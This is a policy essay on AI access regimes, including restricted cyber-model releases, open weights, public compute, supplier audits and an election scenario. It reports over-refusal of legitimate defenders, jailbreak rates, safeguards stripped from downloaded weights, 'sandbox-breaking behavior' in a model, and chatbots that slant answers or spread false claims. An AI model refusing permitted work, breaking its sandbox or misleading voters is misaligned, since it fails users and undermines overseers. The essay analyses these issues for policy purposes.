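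If appeal depended on the share instead of its square, the rival would attract 33% of people choosing and would grow from the start. Lock-in therefore depends on how much people rely on popularity when they can't judge accuracy themselves.

People often can't tell which AI tools deserve their trust. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories raised people's trust in AI more than one that debunked them. AI systems can also make one another's work seem credible by citing it. By March 2026, they had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, according to research that Koch and Posztos cite. Someone could therefore encounter Grokipedia's claims in another assistant's answer without having chosen it as a source.

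This might be a reason to delay epistemic tools until they are better, but Forethought doubts that delay would help, because some tool will have the advantage of being first whenever the field develops. If people who worry about lock-in hold back, they may leave that advantage to people who don't worry about it. This argument is convincing when someone else is ready to launch a similar tool, but weaker when a delay of a few months would let developers discover how a tool misleads people before millions rely on it.

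Forethought mainly suggests loosening the loop by making tools open and easy to audit, so that people who disagree about whether a tool is trustworthy can examine a record of what it did. In the example above, a public record of accuracy would let people judge a tool by more than its popularity. It would also help if users could easily move their documents and settings to another tool, or see answers from several suppliers side by side. They could then compare a rival tool with their familiar one without first having to give up the one they know.

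### What wider access changes

Wider access affects these advantages in different ways, and the effect depends partly on whether people share one supplier.

| Advantage | Effect of giving many more people the same tool |
|---|---|
| Control over how the tool behaves | Larger, because each change reaches more people; smaller for those who run their own copies |
| Platform ownership | Unchanged if people can get the tool elsewhere; larger if it comes through the platform |
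| Default placement | Larger if everyone gets the same default |
| Government records and other existing private data | Unchanged |
| Stored conversations | Larger for the supplier |
| Legal power | Unchanged in law, but one order to a shared supplier affects more people |
| Secrecy | Smaller for the tool that people can now use; unchanged for unreleased tools and hidden instructions |
| Trust lock-in | Larger for the tool that spreads first, unless people also get good alternatives |

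Broad access most clearly reduces the advantage of secrecy. Once reporters and opposition researchers have used an AI forecaster, they know roughly what a government could do with the same one and can plan for it.

Broad access most clearly increases the supplier's control. If a supplier can shift its users' opinions by two points, it shifts the country's average opinion by 0.2 points when it serves a tenth of the population and by 1.8 points when it serves nine-tenths. Dividing the same users among nine suppliers would reduce the danger if the suppliers' slants differed, because some would cancel out. It would help much less if all nine had to obey the same government order or had trained their models on the same slanted encyclopedia.

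## What have open and restricted releases shown so far?

A supplier can also decide who gets a model at all. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and OpenAI each built a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Each company gave chosen defenders access to those skills before anyone else. Both models are general-purpose and can also research, forecast and persuade, so these decisions are the closest thing to a test of how suppliers would handle a powerful epistemic tool.

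### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It set up a programme for selected organisations to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so members received computing time as well as access.

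Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 companies, but the White House objected because of security concerns and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied the shortage, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

On 2 June, after weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new members of Project Glasswing in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose members mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

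European institutions had more trouble getting access. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded it after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems European banks rely on. No European institution could see the findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to the model. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice.

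SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had received access, but ENISA had only an agreement in principle. According to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), the European Commission confirmed a month later that the offer had not yet led to access. ENISA began testing a later version, Mythos 5, in September, five months after the first announcement. It still lacked the newest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

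OpenAI gave ENISA its own new model within about a week of release. The difference may have had little to do with principle, since OpenAI had been courting the EU while Anthropic was under pressure. The Commission had also gained leverage. In the spring, its spokesman had told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that it would ensure access to Mythos if necessary once its new enforcement powers began in August. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether the pressure made any difference.

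### The order that switched off two models

The US government caused part of the European delay. By 12 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its strongest model with extra safeguards, to the general public. That evening the government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

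The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. In its view, the method revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also conceded that all safeguards in the industry have some gaps, and that someone would probably find a method that defeats them broadly. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

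The government later lifted the controls, and access widened in several steps.

| When (2026) | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more members |
| 12 June | A US order leads Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone |
| By August | With US approval, Anthropic restores Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations; business customers can then have it scan their code |
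| September | ENISA starts testing Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security teams and individual researchers can apply for Mythos 5.1 through three tiers of access |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted users |
| 30 November | Vetted US public-sector security teams can use Mythos 5.2 in a government cloud |

The August step came with $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) once their credits ran out, but the price later fell to a starting rate of $8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security researchers working alone could apply about six months after the first partners got access, but only for the lowest tier.

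### Time for defenders

The case for Glasswing is that somebody would soon build a similar model and might release it without safeguards. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the same class within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind in cyber skills, which suggests a similar timeline. If that lag held, anyone could download a model about as capable as Mythos Preview by around the end of 2026.

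By early June, the first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by Anthropic's own count, or about 200 each. That figure counts flaws found rather than fixed, and Anthropic says the new bottleneck is checking, reporting and repairing them. A maintainer who received 200 reports and could repair ten flaws a month would need 20 months to fix them all, and a leak of the list during that time would help attackers.

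Defenders who get early access to one model also still miss flaws that the next model can find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with successive Claude models all year. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), one of its engineers said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also says that an unnamed security firm found one in six of the confirmed bugs only with Mythos, after trying other leading models. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders win once they have found nearly every flaw, but each better AI system makes new flaws findable, so defenders have more left to find. They therefore need early access to each new system, so somebody has to keep choosing who gets it.

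### One company as the judge

Glasswing also gave Anthropic the power to decide who could defend themselves with the best tool. Anthropic wrote the criteria, chose the members and set the price. Under the current rules of its *Cyber Verification Program*, a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but to the same company. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The company seems aware of the problem, since it suggested at launch that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run the work.

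The criterion was reasonable for software, but it measured importance by the number of people an attack would affect. A newspaper with 20 reporters would not qualify, even though a government that wanted to identify a source would attack that newspaper. The newspaper still benefits from the fixes that Apple and Microsoft make to the software on its reporters' computers, but it can't use the model to check the system it built for receiving leaked documents.

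The US government soon joined Anthropic in deciding who got access. The White House opposed one expansion, the June order removed everyone's access in an evening, and the government now helps review every application for the highest tier. This gives some protection against a company that favours its friends but none against the government itself, and a foreign ministry or newspaper has no vote in either organisation.

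### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released most of GPT-6 Astra's capabilities to the public but held back its cyber capability. In August, before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

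The public release began two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with access for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's programme for defenders, to follow. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the higher tier, Daybreak Red, as a route to specialised models for more advanced research. In November OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber in stages. Selected Red customers got it first, and other approved Red customers were to get it within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

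In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for the previous model. About one in twelve got past the model's own refusals, so stopping them would depend on other safeguards.

Strict safeguards also block honest people. Axios reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some researchers complain the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks hindered defenders without protecting anyone.

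Suppliers have a financial interest in who gets access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. This gives OpenAI a reason to admit more defenders quickly, which is useful, but also to favour those who can pay.

### From security tools to epistemic tools

The most encouraging part of this record is how soon the public got the general skills. Fable 5 arrived about two months after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the public and restricted versions are now the same underlying model. The extra safeguards apply to cybersecurity and biology. A newspaper can therefore study a 700-page bill with the same underlying model that vetted organisations use. During the two months before Fable, though, Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public because of one dangerous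 skill, so the public also went without its help in reading bills.

Withholding a model's skills in persuasion or political strategy would be harder than withholding its cyber skills. Safeguards can detect many attempts to write code for attacking a computer, but a request for the most convincing case for a pensions reform looks the same whether it comes from a minister, a critic preparing a reply or a student.

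Vetting would be harder too, since each side in a dispute over beliefs claims to be the defender. The evidence Anthropic accepts for its middle tier, such as security certificates, business registration and a named team, shows that an organisation is established and competent. A ministry could supply similar evidence more easily than a new opposition party could, and the check would not show whether either meant to mislead people.

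Fifty organisations could protect a large part of the world by repairing widely used software, but a good forecast helps only the people who see it. Giving 50 ministries and banks early access to an AI strategist would not make anyone else safer. Early access for newspapers, auditors and courts would be more like Glasswing, because they publish much of what they find.

Vetting also exposes users' work to the supplier, which may bother newspapers more than security firms. Anthropic keeps customers' conversations with Mythos for 30 days to check for misuse, with exceptions for some customers.

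### A mathematics model that stayed inside OpenAI

Companies also have research tools that no outsider can use. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. They account for much of the sudden progress on the Erdős problems that Epoch AI tracks.

Outsiders can check the proofs by computer where a Lean version exists, and by reading them otherwise. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who produced it or how many attempts failed first. But outsiders can't tell from the proofs alone how many problems the model failed to solve, how much people helped it, or what else the company used it for.

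This kind of openness would be much less useful for political research. Someone who predicted 1,444 yes-or-no events by tossing a coin could wait for the results and publish only the correct predictions, about 722 of them. To prove that a secret forecaster was good, its owner would have to publish all its forecasts before the events. That would give away much of the advantage, so a government or company that wanted to keep it would publish nothing.

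Public announcements show only the minimum time between a company having a model internally and releasing one to the public. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before announcing it in April, and the public got Fable about two months after that. About four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI had already tested it enough to issue a warning. Both companies chose when to reveal their models, so the true gaps were longer. The mathematics model's developer used it to produce hundreds of results while outsiders had no access.

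### Why an open release can't be undone

Anthropic and OpenAI could stage access because the models ran on computers they controlled or under contracts they could enforce. Suppliers have also tried to stage the release of downloadable models. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the risks between releases (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

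Solaiman calls limits on who may download a model unreliable, because researchers share files with colleagues and the supplier can't watch them do it. The limits still slow the spread, but a single leak permanently ends a staged release. With a hosted model, the supplier can cancel a password that a user has shared.

Most safeguards are not part of the model. The table compares what happens to them when people download the weights.

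| Safeguard | While the supplier runs the model | After someone downloads it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals the model learned in training | Users can only try to talk their way around them | Users can train them away |
| Separate programs that check requests and answers | Every request goes through them | They run only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | The supplier can spot misuse and stop it | The supplier sees nothing |
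| Improving the safeguards | One update covers everyone | Old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible within hours | Impossible |

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of these options as permanent, but counts it as a benefit that the supplier cannot change or discontinue the model. Under the June order, a newspaper that relied on Fable lost it in an evening because of a dispute it had no part in. If the newspaper had been using its own copy of an open-weight model, the order would not have interrupted its work.

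Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully contain a model either. Someone can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation, which copies some of the original's abilities without its weights or safeguards. OpenAI says it is seeing groups attempt this more often. The copy is likely to be worse than the original, but its owner can run it without anyone's permission.

### Influence operations

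An influence operation is a hidden campaign to change what people believe, usually through accounts that pretend to be ordinary citizens. Suppliers generally forbid using their models for this. Anthropic, for example, bans election interference in every tier of its security programme, no matter how carefully it has vetted the user. To enforce the ban, suppliers have to notice the activity in their own records and close the accounts. They publish threat reports on some of the operations they catch this way.

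Threat reports are better evidence of how an operation worked than of how much it achieved. A supplier can see that an account asked for 5,000 comments about a politician, but it needs data from the platform that carried them to know how many real people read them. Those readers may not have been persuaded. Few voters replied to the Wisconsin campaign, even though it texted them openly, and an operation that has to build an audience from nothing may do worse.

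These reports also can't include operations that use a downloaded model. If a supplier closes 20 networks one year and ten the next, propagandists may have given up, become better at hiding, or moved to an open-weight model on their own machines. They might lose little persuasive power by moving, since extra training made a small open model as persuasive as GPT-4o in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Investigators would then have to find the operation through its posts, its payments or a mistake on its servers. The experience with Mythos and Astra doesn't show how often this happens, because both programmes dealt with attacks on software.

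### What the record can and can't measure

Restricted release delayed the spread of the strongest cyber skills. At the end of November, almost eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos, only vetted users could get its full capabilities. We can't tell from the count of flaws how many attacks this prevented, because attackers might never have found most of the 10,000 and might already have known about some.

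Because access was staged, researchers could compare software whose maintainers joined Glasswing in April with similar software whose maintainers joined in June or later, and record whether attackers or defenders found each flaw first. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic admitted the most important software first, and attackers probably prefer to target that software too. Suppliers that can't admit everyone at once could make such comparisons more reliable by choosing at random among equally suitable applicants.

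The same method could test an epistemic tool. If a supplier could serve only 50 of 100 local newspapers at first, it could choose them by lottery, and researchers could then check whether those 50 exposed more misconduct than the other 50. Publishing the weights would rule out that comparison, because all 100 newspapers, and the councils they report on, could download the tool on the same day.

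## Which access policy fits which conditions?

Giving a model to 50 newspapers chosen by lottery and publishing its weights would both widen access to an epistemic tool, but they would solve different problems. The lottery could give the newspapers the newest model, but they would still depend on its supplier. Publishing the weights would end that dependence but would also give the model to everyone the newspapers investigate. Governments and suppliers can choose from six main policies and combine most of them.

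### Open weights

A newspaper that downloads a model has a copy that no supplier can monitor, change or switch off, but that model is several months behind the best closed ones.

The policy works well when an older model is good enough for the task and downloading it gives attackers little help. Reading a 700-page bill meets both conditions. A model that can find the clause exempting a ministry from audit will stay useful to a newspaper for years. It would help the ministry little, because the ministry already knows where the clause is.

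Persuasion is a harder case, because a propagandist could repeat the extra training that made a small Llama model as persuasive as GPT-4o. A supplier cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it should first find out how well people can correct the model's false claims. It could offer the model as a hosted service for a year before publishing the weights and study how people misuse it, though newspapers would then wait longer for a copy of their own.

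### General access through a supplier

A government can also pay a supplier to give everyone an account. Estonia's national AI Leap programme took this approach in schools, aiming to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students and 3,000 teachers access to AI tools from September 2025, starting with a version of ChatGPT.

Test scores could show whether such a programme helps students learn, but not whether it makes them easier to mislead. In his article on AI and epistemics for Forethought, Finnveden suggests an experiment to test whether an AI misleads people. Evaluators would let people talk to the AI about a subject and then ask them factual questions about related topics. If people did systematically worse after the conversation, the AI might be misleading them. A school system could adapt this experiment by randomly assigning classes to study a pension reform with either the chatbot or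 ordinary textbooks. A slanted chatbot might improve students' essays and still leave them with more false beliefs about the reform.

General access works best when many people need everyday help and can choose among independent suppliers. A single national contract reduces both choice and independence. If a government bought accounts for 10 million adults at $20 a month, it would pay the supplier $2.4 billion a year. Citizens would then be checking the government with a tool from a company that had a strong reason to please it. Vouchers that people could spend with any approved supplier would reduce this problem, provided the government didn't approve only suppliers that favored it.

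### Early access for defenders

Staged access, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, gives defenders time to prepare before attackers get the same capability. It suits cases where the supplier can identify the defenders and where their repairs protect everyone else.

A supplier could do something similar with a more persuasive model by letting newsrooms and election officials use it two months before campaigns can. The newsrooms and officials could ask it to argue for false claims about postal voting, see which arguments recur, and publish answers to those before the campaign starts. This would help if the model tended to repeat its arguments, but much less if it invented a new one for each voter.

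The supplier would also have to decide who counts as a defender. A ministry could reasonably ask for early access to protect the public from foreign propaganda, and then use what it learned in its own campaign. Giving opposition parties early access too would reduce that advantage, but would bring the policy closer to simultaneous access.

### Simultaneous access for rival institutions

Under this policy, the legislature, the courts, opposition parties and the press get a model on the same day as the executive, with the same limits on use. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1, so legislators and judges could use it on the same terms as the executive. But the General Services Administration, an executive agency, arranged the deal. A programme meant to check the executive would need separate contracts that the executive could not cancel.

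The government's own contract could set the timing. For example, the supplier could promise not to give a ministry any model it had not already offered to a list of named institutions. The list would have to include parties from outside the government and give new ones a way to join. Otherwise it would protect the existing parties from newcomers as well as from the ministry.

Institutions also need a way to judge whether to trust what they receive. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden points out that how they can do this depends on their own skills. A busy judge may have to rely on the tool's track record or on someone else's endorsement. An organisation that can develop AI could repeat a company's main experiments, or even a whole training run. Finnveden suggests working out what auditors and opposition parties would need to check a developer's most important claims, then pressing these groups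 to acquire it. He also suggests surveying different groups about what would convince them.

Simultaneous access works while its recipients are still rivals and can act on what they learn. If a governing party has already filled the courts with loyalists, giving judges an excellent research assistant will mostly help them write better rulings in the government's favor. The policy also fails if the executive gets a model secretly, because no one else knows to ask for the same access.

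### Public computing time

Governments can pay for computing for people who couldn't otherwise afford it. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers and educators with computers, data and AI models. Its pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The National Science Foundation, which leads it, counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners.

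In September 2026 the NSF announced $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. GovExec (2026) reports that NAIRR had been due to expire in January 2026 before the NSF began making it permanent. The money pays for coordination, a website and help for users, while public supercomputers and private partners provide the computing. GovExec names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among those partners. Researchers who used NAIRR to study one of these companies could therefore depend on that company for their tools.

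The European Union has 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with support for people developing AI. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the public body that oversees them, they and 13 smaller "antennas" offer free help to startups and other small companies. In October 2025, the European Commission put the EU and national commitment to them at more than €2.6 billion. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) puts the factories' planned size at up to 25,000 H100 equivalents each (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip). If 1,000 organisations shared a factory of that size equally, each would have the equivalent of 25 H100s, which is enough to run a large open-weight model, but a frontier developer trains its models on tens of thousands.

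The EU also plans up to seven "gigafactories". Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from private investors (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*). But only about €1 billion is committed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026). That matches the most the EU could pay in the first phase, which is €100 million for each of four projects and €200 million for each of three.

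These sums are small beside the spending of one large AI company. Meta (2026) reported capital spending of $34.9 billion for July to September 2026, or about $380 million a day. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that this was nearly double the figure a year earlier. Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion over the whole year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion.

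| Public programme | Money | How long Meta takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | Just over 2 hours |
| EU AI factories and antennas | More than €2.6 billion | About 8 days |
| Gigafactories, public money | Up to €10 billion | About a month |
| Gigafactories, public and private money | About €30 billion | About three months |

The table uses an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro. The comparison is rough because Meta's figure also includes buildings and equipment for its ordinary services, while NAIRR's excludes the computing its partners contribute.

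A public programme can be useful to a newspaper without matching Meta's resources. The attempts that solved Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each. NAIRR's operations centre costs $7 million a year, which would pay for 17,500 attempts at hard research questions at $400 each. That budget could not train a frontier model, so the programme's users would still need a supplier or an open-weight model.

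Public computing time can narrow a research gap if an independent body decides who gets it. The EU's call for tenders describes the gigafactories as serving researchers, public authorities, entrepreneurs and companies. A ministry is a public authority, and a newspaper might qualify as a company, but an opposition party doesn't clearly fit any of these groups. Private partners may also influence who gets time. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* explains that the EU can pay at most 17% of a gigafactory's capital costs and that participating states must at least match its share. If they only match it, private investors would have to cover about two-thirds.

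Public computing can also arrive too late or be unsuited to its users' work. EuroHPC JU extended one gigafactory deadline to February 2027 to let national governments finish their budget procedures, and a site can take up to 18 months to open after its contract is signed. An opposition party with an election in 2027 will probably get nothing from such a site. Kyosovska and Renda (2025) ask in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* whether the factories' locations and hardware suit the AI that Europeans are likely to use. A newsroom, for example, needs to run existing models at short notice, so a machine booked weeks ahead for long training jobs would be little help.

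### Duties on suppliers

Governments can require suppliers to disclose how their tools behave and to let outsiders check. This gives everyone who shares a tool some protection from the company that controls it, though it doesn't give anyone a new tool.

One duty is to publish a model's behaviour rules, often called a model spec, which describe what the developer trained the model to do. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends that users always get these rules and that developers publish how well their models follow them. The second recommendation matters because a model may not follow its published rules. By xAI's account, Grok spent part of July 2025 following instructions the company had discarded.

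A digital fingerprint would help auditors notice changes like this. It is a short code calculated from a file, and altering the file changes the code. The coup report suggests fingerprinting a model's weights right after training, storing the fingerprint in several safe places and regularly checking the weights against it. Auditors would need a separate fingerprint for the system prompt, since someone can rewrite the prompt without changing the weights.

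A fingerprint can't reveal a bias that was already in the model when training ended. The coup report recommends letting independent auditors look for one by examining the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and a record of every change to it. Developers will want to protect trade secrets. Finnveden suggests they could describe how they collected and filtered their data without releasing all of it, and that auditors and whistleblowers could help outsiders decide whether to believe the description.

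Auditors can also test a tool from the outside. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, proposes regular public reports on how many of an AI's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false. Evaluators could check whether the AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. They could also ask it two similar questions, only one of which affects the developer's interests, and check whether its answer to that one is more evasive or relies on different sources.

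Laws could also require companies to disclose what their unreleased models can do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Meta invests every four minutes. The law covers dangers such as mass deaths, so a company might not have to report a secret model that forecasts politics. The coup report recommends that companies also disclose how skilled their models are at strategy and persuasion, who uses them, and with how much compute.

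Finnveden suggests a law against paying for favourable answers. It would restrain a ministry that wanted to buy them, but not an owner who slanted his own chatbot. It would also be hard to apply to a supplier that flattered a government in the hope of winning a contract. Finnveden is more cautious about a law against AI systems stating blatant falsehoods, since politicians could use it to push their own agendas.

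Duties on suppliers work where auditors are independent of both the supplier and the government, and where courts will enforce the rules. If the ministry that benefits from a slant also appoints the auditors, their approval may make the tool more dangerous by leading people to trust it. These duties also can't control what people do with altered copies of open-weight models.

### One election, three problems

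Suppose an election is 30 days away. The governing party has $5 million to run a chatbot that talks with voters, and $500,000 for research computing. The opposition has a tenth of each. Both parties and most voters use the same company's assistant.

#### The budget gap

Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation in 2025. At that price, the governing party can hold about 1.36 million conversations and the opposition 136,000. Computing accounts for only about 5 cents of the price, so a public programme that gave the opposition free computing for its chatbot would let it hold about 1,900 more conversations.

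The same programme could do much more for research. A grant worth $200,000 would raise the opposition's research budget from $50,000 to $250,000, half the governing party's. With the exponent of 0.38 suggested by the Erdős problems, the opposition's chance of winning a research contest against the governing party would rise from 29% to 43%. The size of this gain is uncertain because the exponent comes from a few results in mathematics.

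Public computing time therefore addresses the gap in research budgets but not in outreach. Closing the outreach gap would take limits on campaign spending, public campaign funds or free advertising space. Giving both parties the same model leaves both budget gaps in place, though it stops the governing party from having a better model as well as more money.

#### The supplier's leverage

Suppose the company hopes to win a large government contract. Its assistant starts to warn about high costs in 20% of its answers about the opposition's pension plan, but in only 10% of its answers about the government's. An individual voter is unlikely to notice the difference.

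An auditor who asked about 200 questions on each plan would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. The company might reply that the opposition's plan really does cost more. To rule that out, the auditor could invent plans, attach each party's name to half of them at random, and ask about those. If the warnings still depended on the party's name, differences between the plans could not explain it.

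Duties on suppliers deal with this most directly, because they give the auditor access and can force the company to correct the slant. The audit has to produce findings while there is still time to act on them, so it should begin well before the campaign and continue through it. Open weights would protect the opposition's own analysts, who could work from a copy that the company can't change, but they wouldn't protect voters, who would still be asking the company's assistant.

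#### Corrections that come too late

Ten days before the election, the governing party's chatbot starts falsely telling pensioners that the opposition will cut their pensions by a fifth. The conversations are private, so four days pass before a newspaper hears about the claim and publishes a correction. By then, 40% of the pensioners who heard the claim have voted by post.

The correction can reach at most the other 60%. With the figures from Costello and colleagues' first experiment (a rise of 13.6 points and a correction of 19.2), even a correction that reached everyone who had not yet voted would leave the group's belief in the claim 2.1 points higher than before. It would also not change votes already cast.

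If the newspaper published a correction after one day, when only 10% had voted, and it reached everyone else, it could cancel the average effect by working at 79% of the strength measured in the experiment. Simultaneous access helps if it starts before the campaign. The opposition and the press could ask the AI strategist what they would say about pensions if they were the governing party, and prepare a sourced reply. Early access for election officials would help in the same way.

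Preparation won't help if nobody knows that the chatbot has started making the claim. The law could also require campaigns to give an election authority their chatbots' instructions on the day they use them, along with a sample of conversations with voters' names removed. The authority would have to publish the instructions quickly and would need protection from the government. The company behind the general assistant could also correct the claim for every pensioner who asked about it, as long as it could answer accurately without waiting for the government's approval.

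### Disclosing a misuse that nobody can block

Researchers may discover misuse that is very hard to stop, such as a way of training a chatbot to change people's beliefs so that no later correction works. The forum commenter who raised the antidote question thought people would want to know about such cases and develop responses, but perhaps without publicizing the cases indiscriminately.

One reason for openness is that the researchers can't know who will need the warning. The next target might be a local newspaper in another country, which won't be on any list of trusted defenders. Other researchers also have to examine the result to find out whether it is true. Secrecy can even create the problem that broad access is meant to solve, because the few people who know about the method could use it while everyone else remained unprepared.

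Withholding details makes more sense when defenders can do little with them. Security researchers often report a software flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, which gives the maker time to fix it. Beliefs can't be fixed in the same way, so everyone might be just as vulnerable when the period ends. Publishing would then mainly give instructions to more attackers.

Whether to publish a method depends on how many more groups would use it to cause harm and how much publication would help defenders stop them. Suppose two groups know the method, each makes one attempt, and defenders stop 10% of attempts. On average, 1.8 attempts succeed. If publication raised the number of groups to ten and helped defenders stop 60% of attempts, four would succeed. Publication would reduce the harm only if defenders could stop more than 82% of attempts, which they probably could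 not do for a misuse that is hard to block.

The answer can change if one of the two groups is the government. Suppose a successful attempt by the government would do ten times as much harm as one by anyone else. Expected harm then falls from 9.9 units (90% of 11) before publication to 7.6 (40% of 19) afterwards. Publication helps here, even though more attempts succeed, because the government's attempt becomes less likely to succeed. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone worried about concentrated power may favour more openness than someone worried about terrorism.

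Researchers can often publish a warning without the method, as they did with the debater experiments when they kept most of the transcripts private. A newspaper can use the published result to decide how quickly it must respond, without seeing the transcripts.

Someone still has to receive the full details, but if researchers told only the government, they might be telling the actor with the most to gain from misuse. For sensitive information about AI projects, the coup report from Forethought recommends telling several parties that can check one another, much like the group it recommends for access to AI strategy tools. Auditors would check whether each redaction was justified. The same arrangement would suit a dangerous finding about persuasion, because a supplier could otherwise call any embarrassing result too dangerous to publish. A review date would also help, since the reasons for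 secrecy may disappear once other people discover the method.

### Matching policies to conditions

| Condition | Policy that fits best | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| An older model is good enough, and attackers gain little from it | Open weights | Computers to run the model |
| A supplier or government might cut users off | Open weights | A copy downloaded before the dispute |
| Many people need everyday help | General access | Several independent suppliers |
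| A few experts can prepare defences that protect everyone | Early access for defenders | A fair way to choose them |
| Rival institutions are independent and can still act | Simultaneous access | Contracts that the executive can't cancel |
| Research budgets are very unequal | Public computing time | An independent body to allocate it |
| Users can't tell whether a shared tool is slanted | Duties on suppliers | Independent auditors and courts |
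| Victory depends on paying to reach more people | None of the six | Campaign finance rules |
| A decision takes effect before anyone can correct the claim behind it | None is adequate | A delay before the decision |
| Someone plans in secret with a secret tool | Disclosure duties help only a little | Whistleblowers |
| A downloadable model persuades people in ways that others can't correct | None after release | Testing before release |
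| One group controls the government, the courts and the main suppliers | None is adequate | Support from outside that group's control |

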